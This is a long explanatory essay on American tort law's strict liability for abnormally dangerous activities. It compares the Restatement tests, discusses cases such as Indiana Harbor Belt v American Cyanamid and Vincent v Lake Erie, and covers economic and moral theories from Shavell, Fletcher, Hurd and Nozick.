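| Danger | Risk of serious harm | High degree of risk; likelihood of great harm | "Foreseeable and highly significant" risk of physical harm |
| Care that must leave a risk | Utmost care | Reasonable care | Reasonable care by all actors |
| Common usage | Rules out strict liability | Counts against it | Rules out strict liability |
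| Place | Not part of the test | A factor | Not a separate condition |
| Value to the community | Not part of the test | Can count against strict liability | Of little direct relevance |
| Method | Every condition must hold | A court weighs six factors | Both conditions must hold |

The biggest disagreement is over value. Lewis & Clark Law School gives the example of a factory that makes computer components "essential to the modern economy" in a mostly residential area. Even with reasonable care, a toxic by-product is likely to drift over neighbours' homes at some point, and it can easily cause serious illness. Under factor (f), the importance of the components is a reason not to compensate the sick neighbours, who would have a better chance of compensation for the same illness if the factory made something less important.

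Kenneth Simons's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (2009) explains why the drafters of the new test dropped an activity's value as a factor. An activity's value can bear on whether it is negligent to carry it on at all. But once a court has decided that the activity is acceptable, its value has little direct bearing on who should pay for its accidents. Common activities tend to be valuable, but in the drafters' view they are weaker candidates for strict liability because they are common, not because they are valuable.

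This seems right, and it is essentially Fuld's argument in *Spano*. English judges had a similar objection to excusing activities of "general benefit". The Maine court took the opposite view in *Dyer*, preferring the Second Restatement partly because its test considers an activity's social desirability. But the same opinion argued that, although blasting is often beneficial, its cost should not fall on "an unfortunate neighbor". That argument is hard to reconcile with factor (f).

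### One blasting job under the three tests

Suppose the blasting firm from the earlier example is working in the middle of a town to clear ground for a hospital. It still has a 1% chance of wrecking a $1 million house, and it can still skip the $50,000 precaution without being negligent.

Under the First Restatement, if a court looked only at this job, the work would not be ultrahazardous, because utmost care presumably includes the $50,000 precaution, which would eliminate the risk. Oddly, the neighbour would then have no claim, since skipping the precaution was not negligent. A court would more likely consider blasting in general, which no amount of care makes completely safe, and hold the firm liable. The court in *Spano* cited the First Restatement in support of liability for blasters.

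Under the Second Restatement, the neighbour can argue that the possible loss is large, that reasonable care leaves a risk, and that few people blast rock. The firm can reply that 1% is not a high degree of risk, that a hospital has to be near the people who use it, and that the town needs one. The neighbour would probably win, and her chances would be better if the firm were clearing the ground for something the town needed less, such as a car showroom.

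The case is easier under the Third Restatement because blasting is uncommon and the drafters treat it as the standard example of an activity that stays dangerous despite reasonable care. The firm would almost certainly have to pay, whether it was blasting for a hospital or a showroom.

### Where probability enters

None of the three tests contains a number, but all of them require a court to judge how dangerous an activity is. Let $p$ be the chance of an accident that remains after reasonable care, and $L$ the loss if it happens. When a careful firm has an accident, it owes

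$$\text{damages} = \begin{cases} L & \text{if the activity is abnormally dangerous} \\ 0 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

The probability $p$ helps to determine which line applies, but has no further effect on the amount.

That makes the classification very important to the victim. Suppose a court would call a 1% chance of destroying a house "highly significant", but not a 1 in 10,000 chance. Two careful firms carry on different activities, one at each level of risk, and each destroys a neighbour's $1 million house. The riskier firm's neighbour gets $1 million, while the safer firm's neighbour gets nothing, although she lost just as much and consented to the risk no more than he did. Strict liability therefore has a threshold of danger, which judges apply without stating it as a figure. This again raises Nozick's question of how small a risk can be before it stops mattering.

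It is hard to tell how large a risk must be to count as "highly significant". Lewis & Clark Law School describes a farmer who takes every reasonable precaution when burning off straw. Such fires still escape about 10% of the time and are then likely to do substantial damage. Ten per cent sounds high enough, but the Restatement gives no figure to confirm it. If most local farmers burn their straw, the rule might not apply anyway, because the burning would be a common activity.

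Courts do not always have to repeat this judgment for every accident. Where they have classified blasting as a whole, a blaster who reduces the chance of damage on one job to 1 in 10,000 is still liable if the damage happens. Maine's case-by-case approach loses some of this advantage.

Two other uses of probability can be confused with how likely an accident was beforehand. Plaintiffs such as the Dyers must show that the blasting more probably than not caused the damage, but this concerns the strength of their evidence about what happened. Under the First Restatement, the defendant owed damages only to people whom he should have recognised as likely to be harmed if the activity miscarried. Like Blackburn's test, this concerns who would be in danger once something had gone wrong.

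### Limits on what victims can recover

Strict liability under the Third Restatement covers physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to property, so a shop that loses customers because the police close the street after an explosion has no claim under section 20. The American rule is broader than the English one in that it allows damages for personal injury. Exner, for example, recovered for her own injuries as well as for damage to the house.

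As in most of tort law, neighbours cannot claim damages for the danger alone. Exner had a claim for being thrown out of bed when the dynamite hut exploded, but Augustus Hand assumed that she could not have obtained an injunction to have the dynamite moved beforehand.

The harm must also be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. Simons quotes the Second Restatement's example of a tame bear, whose owner is strictly liable if it mauls someone. If the bear escapes and falls asleep on a road at night, and a careful driver runs into it, the owner is liable only if negligent, because being an obstacle in the dark is not what makes bears dangerous. Similarly, a pedestrian who trips over a blaster's toolbox would have to prove negligence.

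The plaintiff's conduct can reduce or defeat the claim. Under the older rule, a plaintiff's carelessness usually made no difference, but a plaintiff who had knowingly accepted the risk recovered nothing. Section 25 of the Third Restatement instead reduces the damages by the plaintiff's share of responsibility. If a court finds a neighbour 20% responsible for a $1 million loss, she gets $800,000.

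People who approach the danger for their own benefit cannot claim under strict liability, though they can still sue for negligence. A neighbour injured by an animal that escapes from a zoo has a strict liability claim, but an injured visitor to the zoo does not. A landowner who asks a firm to blast on his land also has no strict liability claim if the blasting damages his own building. Strict liability thus mainly protects people on whom somebody else has imposed the risk.

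### Strong reasons for a narrow rule

The drafters of the Third Restatement were modest about the theory behind all this. In a note introducing the chapter, they wrote that there is "no single theory for strict liability in tort", and that each of its rules has its own history and its own balance of reasons. Simons thinks this is too pessimistic. He finds six reasons in the drafters' comments and accepts five of them:

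- it encourages care where negligence would be hard to prove;
- it discourages people from doing too much of a dangerous activity;
- the victim does not impose a similar risk in return;
- the victim does not share the benefit;
- the community thinks it fair.

He rejects the remaining one, that the blaster is the "exclusive" cause of the harm, because the victim's house also had to be there for the blast to damage it. Also, if a driver has a sudden heart attack and hits a pedestrian, most people would say that the driver alone caused the injury, yet the law does not hold the driver strictly liable.

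Simons's main criticism is that the five good reasons would justify far more strict liability than the Restatement allows. A pedestrian who never drives imposes no comparable risk on motorists, but she has to prove negligence if one hits her, because driving is common. The common usage condition even protects some activities that only one company carries on. Under the drafters' comments, supplying gas or electricity counts as common because the pipes and wires reach most homes. Simons finds the idea of being "connected" to an activity very elastic. He argues that if the real point is that customers benefit from the gas, the drafters should rely on that benefit rather than on how common the pipes are.

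Courts have refused to apply strict liability to gas lines, power lines, underground petrol tanks and the transport of dangerous chemicals. In some states, blasting is the only activity that qualifies.

The drafters began with the decided cases and then looked for reasons to fit them, which partly explains why the fit is loose. Simons also suspects that strict liability is easier to accept when it costs little. Making blasters pay for the occasional cracked wall is a modest burden compared with making motorists pay for every accident they cause. He wanted the drafters to be more open about their fear of burdening legitimate activities. If he is right, the concern for industry that led Earl to reject *Rylands* in 1873 still keeps the rule narrow, mostly through the requirement that an activity be uncommon.

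## The leaking tank car: Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid

On the morning of 9 January 1979, a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile arrived at a freight yard just south of Chicago. American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, had loaded the car in Louisiana a week earlier and was sending it to another of its plants, in New Jersey. Factories use acrylonitrile to make acrylic fibres, plastics and dyes. It is highly toxic, may cause cancer, and can catch fire at temperatures as low as 30°F, just below freezing.

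Several hours later, workers at the yard noticed liquid gushing from the bottom of the car, where the lid on an outlet had broken. It took two hours to stop the leak. Nobody knew how much had escaped, so the authorities evacuated the homes nearby. The US District Court later put the spill at 2,000 to 4,000 gallons and the number of evacuees at about 3,000. They were away for only a few hours, and nobody was hurt. But the state of Illinois ordered the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, to decontaminate the site, and the cleanup cost $981,022.75.

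The railroad, a small company that moved cars from one larger line to another, sued Cyanamid for the money. It argued that Cyanamid had negligently maintained the tank car, which it was leasing. It also argued that sending acrylonitrile in bulk through a big city was abnormally dangerous, so Cyanamid should pay however careful it had been. Judge Moran accepted the strict liability argument and gave the railroad judgment without a trial. Sykes (2007) recounts in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* that Moran relied mostly on the location, since a spill does far more harm in a residential area than in open country. Moran also thought the activity uncommon, because very few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car, even if those few do it almost every day.

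Cyanamid appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, and won in 1990. Richard Posner, the scholar who had argued that making a careful injurer pay only transfers money, wrote the opinion.

### Why Posner thought care was enough

Both sides agreed that Illinois would follow the Second Restatement and its six factors. In the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, Posner suggested starting with whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Negligence is the normal rule, and he saw no need to depart from it when care can prevent the accident. Strict liability becomes useful when careful people still have accidents, because the harm can then be reduced only by moving the activity, doing less of it, or stopping.

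His model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the vegetables while rushing to help him. Nobody could steer a balloon accurately in 1822, so more care would not have saved the vegetables, but the balloonist could have gone up outside the city.

Posner thought tank cars were different. Acrylonitrile does not eat through valves, so he concluded that the lid had broken because somebody had been careless. It might have been Cyanamid, the railroad that had brought the car north, the company that owned the car, or the Indiana Harbor Belt itself. Moran had found that moving large quantities of anything carries an inevitable risk of derailment or some other calamity. Posner dismissed this as the truism that "anything can happen". He wanted to know how likely a spill was if everyone took care, and as far as he could tell,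 the danger was negligible.

Posner made this judgment about probability without any figure for how often well-maintained tank cars leak. He left it to the railroad to show that the risk was substantial. A court that started from the opposite presumption could have agreed with Moran on the same record.

Moran had also worried about a full car spilling in a city, and thought strict liability would encourage companies to find other routes. Posner replied that the American railway network runs through hubs in cities, and that sending every dangerous cargo around those cities would be prohibitively expensive. It might not be safer either, because a detour can mean a longer journey or worse track. Suppose the route through the city has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spill that does $20 million of damage, an expected loss of $200 per trip. If a rural detour cuts the damage to $12 million but doubles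 the chance of a spill, the expected loss rises to $240. Posner also suggested that the houses might be in the wrong place, and compared living beside the yard to building a home between the runways at O'Hare airport.

He also thought the railroad had sued the wrong kind of company. In his view, only activities, not substances, can be abnormally dangerous, and the relevant activity was transport, but the railroad was suing Cyanamid as a manufacturer. He doubted that manufacturers would become "students of railroading" to find the safest route. He was also uneasy about how far the claim reached, since acrylonitrile ranked only 53rd for hazard among the 125 dangerous materials that American railroads carried in the greatest volume. The railroad's lawyer conceded that her argument covered the 52 above it as well.

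Chemical industry groups had told the court that strict liability would devastate them. Posner accused them of exaggerating, since if care prevents nearly all spills, paying for the few that remain would cost little. This is a good point, but it weakens his own position. Sykes observes that if careful companies hardly ever have accidents, there is no compelling reason for or against strict liability.

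The rest of the case makes negligence look less adequate than Posner thought. The negligence claim went back to the lower court, where the railroad again asked for judgment without a trial. According to Sykes, the court refused because Cyanamid produced some evidence that debris on the track or vandals might have damaged the car. Even if Posner was right that someone had been careless, the railroad could still lose because it could not prove who.

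Sykes nevertheless thinks Cyanamid deserved to win, for a reason Posner did not rule on. The Indiana Harbor Belt had accepted the danger, because it knew that dangerous chemicals passed through its yard, took part in transporting them, and could charge for the risk. The 3,000 evacuees had not accepted it, but they were not suing. One of the most influential American opinions on abnormally dangerous activities thus concerned a clean-up bill between two businesses both involved in the activity, which makes it a weak guide to what such businesses owe to strangers.

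### A gasoline trailer in Washington

In *Siegler v. Kuhlman*, the victim plainly had no part in the activity. On the evening of 22 November 1967, Carol House, seventeen, was driving home from her after-school job in Olympia, Washington. A trailer carrying 4,800 gallons of gasoline broke loose from a truck on the highway above, crashed through a fence and landed upside down on her road. Her car ran into the spilled gasoline in the dark and set it alight, and she died in the fire.

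The truck driver had checked the trailer's lights, hitch and tyres before setting out. His employer produced evidence that two springs had snapped under stress that no inspection could have predicted, and the jury found no negligence.

The Supreme Court of Washington overturned that verdict in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972). It held that the jury should at least have been told it could infer negligence from the accident itself, but it found a stronger basis in strict liability. Hidden flaws in the metal, defects in the road and other people's carelessness can all release the gasoline, however careful the haulier is. When thousands of gallons burn, the fire will probably destroy the evidence of why the trailer came loose, which the victim's family would need to prove negligence. Justice Rosellini added that a haulier can spread the loss among the customers who benefit from the deliveries.

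Posner distinguished *Siegler* on three grounds. The defendant there was the haulier, not the manufacturer. Roads have so many hazards that a gasoline truck might well blow up without anyone's negligence. And although acrylonitrile can explode and destroy the evidence, this load had not exploded, so he preferred to wait for a case in which that happened. His last point seems too narrow. The tank car in Chicago survived intact, and the railroad still had trouble proving who had damaged it. Evidence of carelessness can be missing even without a fire, especially when several companies have handled the same equipment.

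### One trip too many

Posner's interest in moving or reducing an activity came from an economic theory that Steven Shavell set out in 1980. Shavell distinguished how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Courts applying negligence look mainly at care. If a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether he was driving carefully, but rarely whether the trip was worth making.

A small example shows the difference, using costs from Shavell (2018), *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. A haulier can make up to three trips a week with a dangerous chemical. Proper care costs $50 per trip and still leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of a spill that does $7 million of damage to other people, so the expected harm is $70 per trip. The most valuable delivery is worth $300 to the haulier, the next $200 and the last $100.

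| Trip | Worth to the haulier | Cost of care | Expected harm to others | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300 | $50 | $70 | $180 gain |
| Second | $200 | $50 | $70 | $80 gain |
| Third | $100 | $50 | $70 | $20 loss |

Under negligence, the haulier takes care on every trip and so pays nothing if there is a spill. The third trip makes a profit of $50, so it goes ahead, although it costs everyone together $20 more than it is worth. Under strict liability, the haulier has to count the $70 as well. The third trip now loses $20, and the haulier makes only two. In symbols, if $b$ is what a trip is worth, $c$ the cost of care, $p$ the chance of a spill and $L$ the damage, a careful haulier makes the trip when

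$$b > c \ \text{ under negligence,} \qquad b > c + pL \ \text{ under strict liability.}$$

This assumes that the haulier could actually pay the $7 million.

Once an activity falls under strict liability, the haulier has to estimate $p$, and the court does not. If the haulier wrongly believes the chance is one in a million, it will count only $7 of expected harm and make the third trip after all. Strict liability therefore controls a risk only as well as the party creating it can estimate its probability.

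Strict liability can also lead firms to take more care. In the earlier blasting example, the firm took the same precautions under either rule, but that assumed a court could identify and assess every precaution. Shavell argues that courts often can't do this in practice. They can seldom tell how often a driver checked the mirrors, or whether a building firm should have replaced an old crane. A firm that pays for every accident has a reason to take these precautions even if no court could find out about them.

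Sykes accepts most of this but adds that victims also make choices. A rancher who must pay for damage by wandering cattle will look after them better, but a neighboring farmer who expects full compensation has less reason to plant the vulnerable crop somewhere else. Courts can reduce the damages if the farmer was careless, but they are no better at judging how much he should have planted than at judging how many cattle the rancher should keep. On this view, economic theory alone cannot settle which rule is better.

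Shavell thinks injurers' choices usually matter more than victims' choices. People who might be killed already have a strong reason to stay away, whoever pays for the harm, and a railway's neighbours can't do much about a chemical spill except move. His view seems right for most imposed risks, though less so when only property is in danger and the owner could easily protect it.

### The exemption for common activities

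Shavell agrees with the Restatements that strict liability should be limited to activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, because the others have little risk left to reduce. He objects to the further condition that the activity must be uncommon. Suppose a blasting firm would train its workers better if it had to pay for every accident. Whether the training is worth its cost doesn't depend on how many other firms do blasting, so if strict liability is a good rule for one such firm, it should be a good rule for a thousand. Exempting common activities gives up the benefit of strict liability where accidents are most frequent.

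He asks readers to imagine that keeping poisonous snakes endangers an owner's neighbours as much as driving endangers cyclists. American law exempts drivers from strict liability, although exempting the few snake owners instead would prevent more injuries. Road accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015.

Courts have also used the word "common" very loosely, for activities that include operating a dam, spraying pesticides, displaying fireworks and transporting hazardous substances. Shavell argues that the advisers on the 1938 Restatement invented the condition that an activity be uncommon rather than finding it in earlier cases, probably because it was a convenient way to limit strict liability. He found no equivalent in any other country. In France, people are generally liable without fault for harm done by things under their control, including delivery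 trucks. England may be closer to the American position than he allows, since *Rickards v Lothian* required a "special use" of land. But Lord Goff refused to excuse the tannery just because its solvent was common in the trade.

Posner had defended the condition that an activity be uncommon by arguing that common activities are probably valuable, so making people pay for accidents would not reduce those activities much. Shavell suspects that this confuses an activity's total value with its value to each person. Driving as a whole is enormously valuable, but a particular trip to the shops on a rainy night may not be. Sykes, who approves of the result in *Indiana Harbor*, also thinks Posner was guessing. Uncommon activities, such as blasting and keeping reservoirs, can be extremely important too.

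Strict liability can prevent harm even when everyone does the same thing, which counts against a different defence, that the damages would cancel out. Shavell imagines farmers who all burn off their fields and each lose $500 a year to fires that spread from their neighbours' land. Each could prevent the harm he causes by taking a $100 precaution, but no court would notice whether he had taken it, so under negligence nobody does. Strict liability leads everyone to take the precaution to avoid paying damages, which leaves each farmer $400 a year better off.

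Shavell's argument is strongest where one side creates nearly all the danger, as trains do for people living beside the track. He does not extend it to collisions between two cars, where each driver may have harmed the other and strict liability does not determine who should pay.

### Benefits to other people

The main objection to Shavell's proposal is that it would discourage useful activities. Part of this is easy to answer, because a firm that has to pay for the damage it causes will stop only if the activity earns too little to cover it. The objection is harder to answer when an activity also benefits people who don't pay for it, which economists call an external benefit. A new railway service may enrich a whole town while the railroad collects only the fares. A company that pays for all the harm it causes but collects only part of the benefit it creates will do too little of the activity.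 People make the same argument about AI.

Shavell gives an example in which each blasting job does $5,000 of harm to third parties and brings them $1,000 of benefits. Ideally the firm would pay the difference, $4,000 per job. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, so there is slightly too little blasting, but under negligence a careful firm pays nothing, so there is far too much. He proposes keeping strict liability and giving the firm a $1,000 subsidy per job, so that it pays a net $4,000.

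The reply works in theory, but courts can't grant subsidies. A legislature would have to measure the external benefits and agree to pay for them. Shavell accepts that without the subsidy, the better rule depends on the size of the harm and the benefits. If the benefits in his example were $4,500 instead of $1,000, the ideal payment would be $500. The firm would then pay $4,500 too much under strict liability, but only $500 too little under negligence. As a rough guide, strict liability comes closer to the ideal payment when the external benefits are less than half the harm.

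The objection also applies to fewer activities than its supporters tend to suggest. Benefits to paying customers are mostly not external, because the seller can charge for them. Textile makers pay Cyanamid for the acrylonitrile they need, so the company's income already reflects the chemical's usefulness to them, and that usefulness is no separate reason to excuse the company from paying for spills.

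### How often courts use the rule

American courts have mostly sided with Posner and refused to impose strict liability where reasonable care could remove the danger. Boston, whose 1999 survey found the doctrine close to extinction, called this obstacle "the negligence barrier". Judges who decided that reasonable care was enough usually had no evidence from the case, and relied on a general sense that nearly all activities can be made safe. Posner's confidence about tank cars fits that pattern.

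Sykes later described American courts as still resistant to expanding strict liability. Carl Bogus blames Posner's opinion for much of this resistance in *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023). Most torts casebooks include the opinion, and Bogus argues that its reasoning is flawed and has taught generations of lawyers to treat strict liability as a rare exception, even for businesses that impose serious risks on others.

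A few decisions do show that the doctrine survives, though not that it is recovering. Maine adopted strict liability for blasting in 2009. The Washington Court of Appeals gave Felix Schuck judgment without a trial against Tom Reinland because it found that Reinland had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity. But the judges admitted that the question was difficult, and also ruled on Schuck's other claims in case the state's highest court disagreed.

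The derailment of a Norfolk Southern train at East Palestine, Ohio, on 3 February 2023 raised many of the same issues on a larger scale. *In re East Palestine Train Derailment* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2024) describes 38 derailed cars, five of them carrying vinyl chloride, a flammable gas that ranked above acrylonitrile on the list of hazardous cargoes Posner used. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion blew the five cars open and burned the contents. The residents who sued were strangers to the activity, like Carol House, and their claims included strict liability. *Norfolk Southern Loses Bid to End East Palestine Crash Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reported that the judge refused the railroad's request to dismiss the case. The ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not establish that carrying vinyl chloride is abnormally dangerous.

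Norfolk Southern also tried to pass on part of the clean-up cost, much as the Indiana Harbor Belt had. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge rejected its attempt to make chemical makers and tank-car owners contribute. Those claims rested on a federal clean-up statute and on negligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, so they did not test Posner's view that a manufacturer is not strictly liable for transport. The railroad had more success over the damages. *Norfolk Southern's Tank Car Co. Liability Claims Head To Trial* (Chiem, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the judge let the railroad's claims against tank-car companies go to trial.

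The derailment began when a wheel bearing overheated on a car full of plastic pellets. The residents blamed poor maintenance. Norfolk Southern alleged that the car's owner had let it stand idle for 565 days and later for another 206, which can separate the grease that keeps a bearing from overheating. On Posner's reasoning, negligence would apply because care could have prevented the accident. The residents would have to prove who had failed to look after the bearing.

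## The ship at the dock: moral arguments for paying for permitted risks

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time the cargo was ashore, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug but could not get one, so they kept the ship tied to the dock. When a rope chafed or snapped, they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage.

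The Supreme Court of Minnesota, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), agreed that it would have been highly imprudent for the ship to leave. The ship's owner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". Judge O'Brien reasoned that if the crew had held the ship with a valuable cable they found lying on the dock, nobody would deny that the cable's owner was owed its value, however sensible it was to take it. He added that a starving man may take food without moral guilt, but should pay for it once he can.

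Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. He also found it odd that, by the majority's reasoning, the ship's owner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had been strong enough to last the night without being replaced.

*Vincent* is a necessity case. Under that doctrine, a person in an emergency may use someone else's property without permission but must pay for any damage. Mooring a ship is ordinary and would not count as abnormally dangerous under any version of the Restatement test. Philosophers discuss the case alongside blasting and reservoirs because in all of them the defendant did nothing wrong and still had to pay. The dock owner in *Vincent* had no right to turn the ship away. O'Brien cited *Ploof v. Putnam*, a Vermont case in which a dock owner's employee untied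 a boat sheltering from a storm, and the dock owner had to pay for the resulting damage to the boat.

The comparison can mislead. The captain knew his ship was damaging the dock, and his employer gained from it. Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, points out that a reservoir owner gains nothing when his reservoir floods a mine, since he also loses the water. If he has benefited at his neighbour's expense, the benefit must come from running the risk.

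### Fletcher's two paradigms

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the law professor George Fletcher tried to bring both kinds of case under one principle. He thought his colleagues were so absorbed in insurance and deterrence that they had stopped asking why it was fair for one person to pay another.

He described two paradigms for deciding cases. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, a court asks whether the risk did society more good than harm. If it did, the victim gets nothing. The Hand formula is the best-known example of this approach. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, a court ignores the benefit to society and compares the risks the two parties imposed on each other. The victim has a right to recover if the defendant's risk was nonreciprocal, meaning that it was greater in degree than the risk the victim imposed in return, or different in kind.

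Reciprocity rests on the principle that everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". People must therefore accept the ordinary dangers they all create for one another, such as those of keeping pets. Anyone who adds an unusual danger must pay if it hurts somebody, and Fletcher regarded the payment as a substitute for the security the victim should have had. He thought the victim could not demand an end to the activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others.

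This accounts for several rules of strict liability. A pilot whose plane crashes into a house is strictly liable because houses do not endanger planes, while a pilot who collides with another plane is liable only for negligence. In *Rylands*, the reservoir exposed the neighbouring miners to a kind of danger that they did not create for its owners. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and their owners could have flooded one another. He would also have decided *Vincent* differently if the case had involved two ships that tied up to the same buoy and scraped together.

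Fletcher gave no figures, but we can compare the two paradigms using invented ones. Suppose a careful driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of doing $500,000 of injury to a particular other road user, an expected harm of $5. A careless driver is ten times as dangerous. The blaster from the earlier examples has a 1% chance of wrecking a $1 million house.

| The two parties | Expected harm from the first to the second | Expected harm from the second to the first | Reciprocity | Reasonableness | Usual American rule |
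|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful drivers | $5 | $5 | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| Careless driver and careful driver | $50 | $5 | First pays | First pays | First pays |
| Careful blaster and neighbour who drives | $10,000 | $5 | First pays | No payment | First pays |
| Careful driver and pedestrian | $5 | About $0 | First pays | No payment | No payment |

Strict liability would achieve very little between two careful drivers. Each would pay the other $5 a year on average, which in Fletcher's terms just replaces the risk of being hurt with the risk of being liable. The neighbour's driving, by contrast, does almost nothing to offset the danger from the blasting. Reciprocity, unlike reasonableness, explains why the blaster has to pay.

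Fletcher accepted that driving imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians, and he listed it with oil spills and sonic booms as a case where the paradigms conflict. But American courts still mostly require injured pedestrians to prove negligence. Reciprocity can't explain that rule, though it might be a good reason to change it.

### Excuses and justifications

Even when a risk was nonreciprocal, Fletcher allowed the defendant two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.*, a taxi driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, with pedestrians nearby. Fletcher thought that the jump created an unreasonable risk but that nobody could fairly have expected the driver to stay.

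Fletcher found the same excuses in strict liability, sometimes under other names. In *Madsen v. East Jordan Irrigation Co.*, blasting frightened the mother mink on a Utah farm, and they killed 230 of their young. The court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated that reaction. It treated this as a question of causation, but he thought it was really excusing the company's ignorance.

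A court that finds a risk justified is judging the act. It recognises a right to take the same risk again, and the victim has no claim. If the court merely excuses the defendant, it is judging the person, and the victim keeps a right to compensation but cannot enforce it against that defendant. Fletcher suggested that victims of excused risks might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

Fletcher argued that American law had blurred this distinction since *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), in which a man separating two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. The court asked whether the man had taken ordinary care, which could mean asking what he should have known at that moment. Later judges asked instead whether a risk was worth taking, even when the defendant was fully aware of it. A tram company could then owe nothing to people hurt when its trams occasionally left the tracks,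 because preventing the accidents would have made fares too expensive. Fletcher wondered why the passengers should benefit while the victims bore the losses.

### Hurd's objections

Hurd argues that Fletcher's theory doesn't work. If a person wrongs his neighbours by creating more than his share of risk, he does so as soon as he creates the risk. A man who keeps an ocelot gains his unfair advantage on the day he brings it home, and he usually loses it on the day the animal mauls a child. So on Fletcher's theory, she argues, people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms", whereas tort law makes them pay only if harm results.

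She also doubts that excuses belong in the theory. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake still has to give it back. If a risk-taker has gained unfairly, it is hard to see why innocent ignorance should let him keep the gain.

Her most damaging objection is to the comparison itself. To decide whether a pit bull creates a nonreciprocal risk, a court would have to add up everything each neighbour does that might hurt the other, including keeping a tractor that could roll or a pond that could flood, and decide which risks are of the same kind. An ocelot pounces from high places and a safe hung over a pavement may fall, so both could count as "risks from above". Fletcher had admitted that no two people do exactly the same things, and that matching a dog against a cat, or a car against a bicycle, is a matter of judgment.

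Hurd goes further and denies that risks exist independently of what people know. If physical events are determined in advance, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was always going to miss. A probability therefore depends on someone's information, and she sees no moral reason to judge a defendant by information that neither party had. She also denies that a risk wrongs anyone if nobody notices it and it never leads to harm.

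The objection about measurement is strongest where the risks are of similar size. We don't need an exact scale to see that a blaster endangers a householder more than she endangers him. The point about information would also apply to the Hand formula, which requires a probability, so it is not a reason to prefer reasonableness.

The argument about taxing risk is harder to answer. If 100 households each face a 1% chance of losing a $1 million house, all of them lose the same security, but on average only one receives any money. A defender of Fletcher could reply that the right to compensation also benefits the other 99, because it works like a free insurance policy. As long as the blaster can pay and money makes up for the loss, each household is as financially secure as it was before. This reply seems to save much of the theory for damaged houses, but much less of it for deaths.

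Hurd concedes that Fletcher can explain some rules that other theories cannot. Courts hold insane people liable for the injuries they cause, although they can't be blamed or deterred. Fletcher can say that insane people impose risks on others that others do not impose on them. In *Herskovits v. Group Health*, a doctor failed to diagnose lung cancer early in a patient who already had a less than even chance of surviving five years. The delay reduced that chance further, and the court allowed a claim although nobody could show that the delay had probably caused the death. Hurd thinks the court was making the defendant pay for the risk. She regards this as a mistake but admits that Fletcher's theory explains it.

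### Nozick's question and Feinberg's cabin

Fletcher mostly assumed that a risky activity could go ahead if it was useful. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked why it should be allowed. He pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with her consent. He asked why any crossing should be forbidden if whoever crosses pays full compensation and, conversely, why any crossing should be allowed without her consent.

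One answer to the first question is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. A man who hears that somebody may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if it happens, is likely to spend the month afraid. Everyone else living under such a system would be afraid too, and those who were never attacked would get nothing for their fear. Nozick thought this a reason to ban assault outright. If the man heard instead that somebody might take his car and pay him in full for it, he would not be afraid in the same way.

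The opposite policy would forbid people from endangering others without their consent. Because people can't bargain with everyone they might injure, it would stop every activity that endangers strangers, including those valuable enough to pay for the harm they do.

Nozick considered three policies for acts that only risk crossing another person's boundary. Society could ban the act, allow it if the risk-taker pays everyone he actually harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers. The second policy is essentially strict liability. Nozick thought the third might be fairer, but it would require a huge number of small payments. He admitted he had found no exact principle for choosing among them.

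Death is the hardest case, because the victim can't collect compensation. Nozick suggested that people could sell their right to it in advance. If the compensation for a death is $10 million and the chance of death is one in a million, a company might buy the right for up to $10. The seller is paid while alive, and the company collects if the seller dies. This works only if the company and the person who owes the money both survive the accident.

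Nozick also asked whether people may take risks when they could not afford to compensate those they might harm. Banning such risks protects others, but it may stop someone who would never have hurt anyone, such as a person with epilepsy who would have driven safely all his life. His solution was to allow the ban but make the people it protects compensate anyone it seriously disadvantages. He did not extend this to a manufacturer who wants to use an especially dangerous process and has other profitable ways to do business, so the neighbours could stop the process and owe him nothing.

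These arguments were part of Nozick's attempt to show that a minimal state is compatible with natural rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, any society still has to decide which dangers to ban and which to charge for.

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg described a case similar to *Vincent*. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks into a stranger's locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was plainly justified, but had infringed the owner's rights and owed him compensation. Her need makes the break-in permissible, so she did nothing wrong by breaking in even if she turns out to be penniless. The starving man in O'Brien's opinion is in the same position, because he has to pay only when he becomes able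 to.

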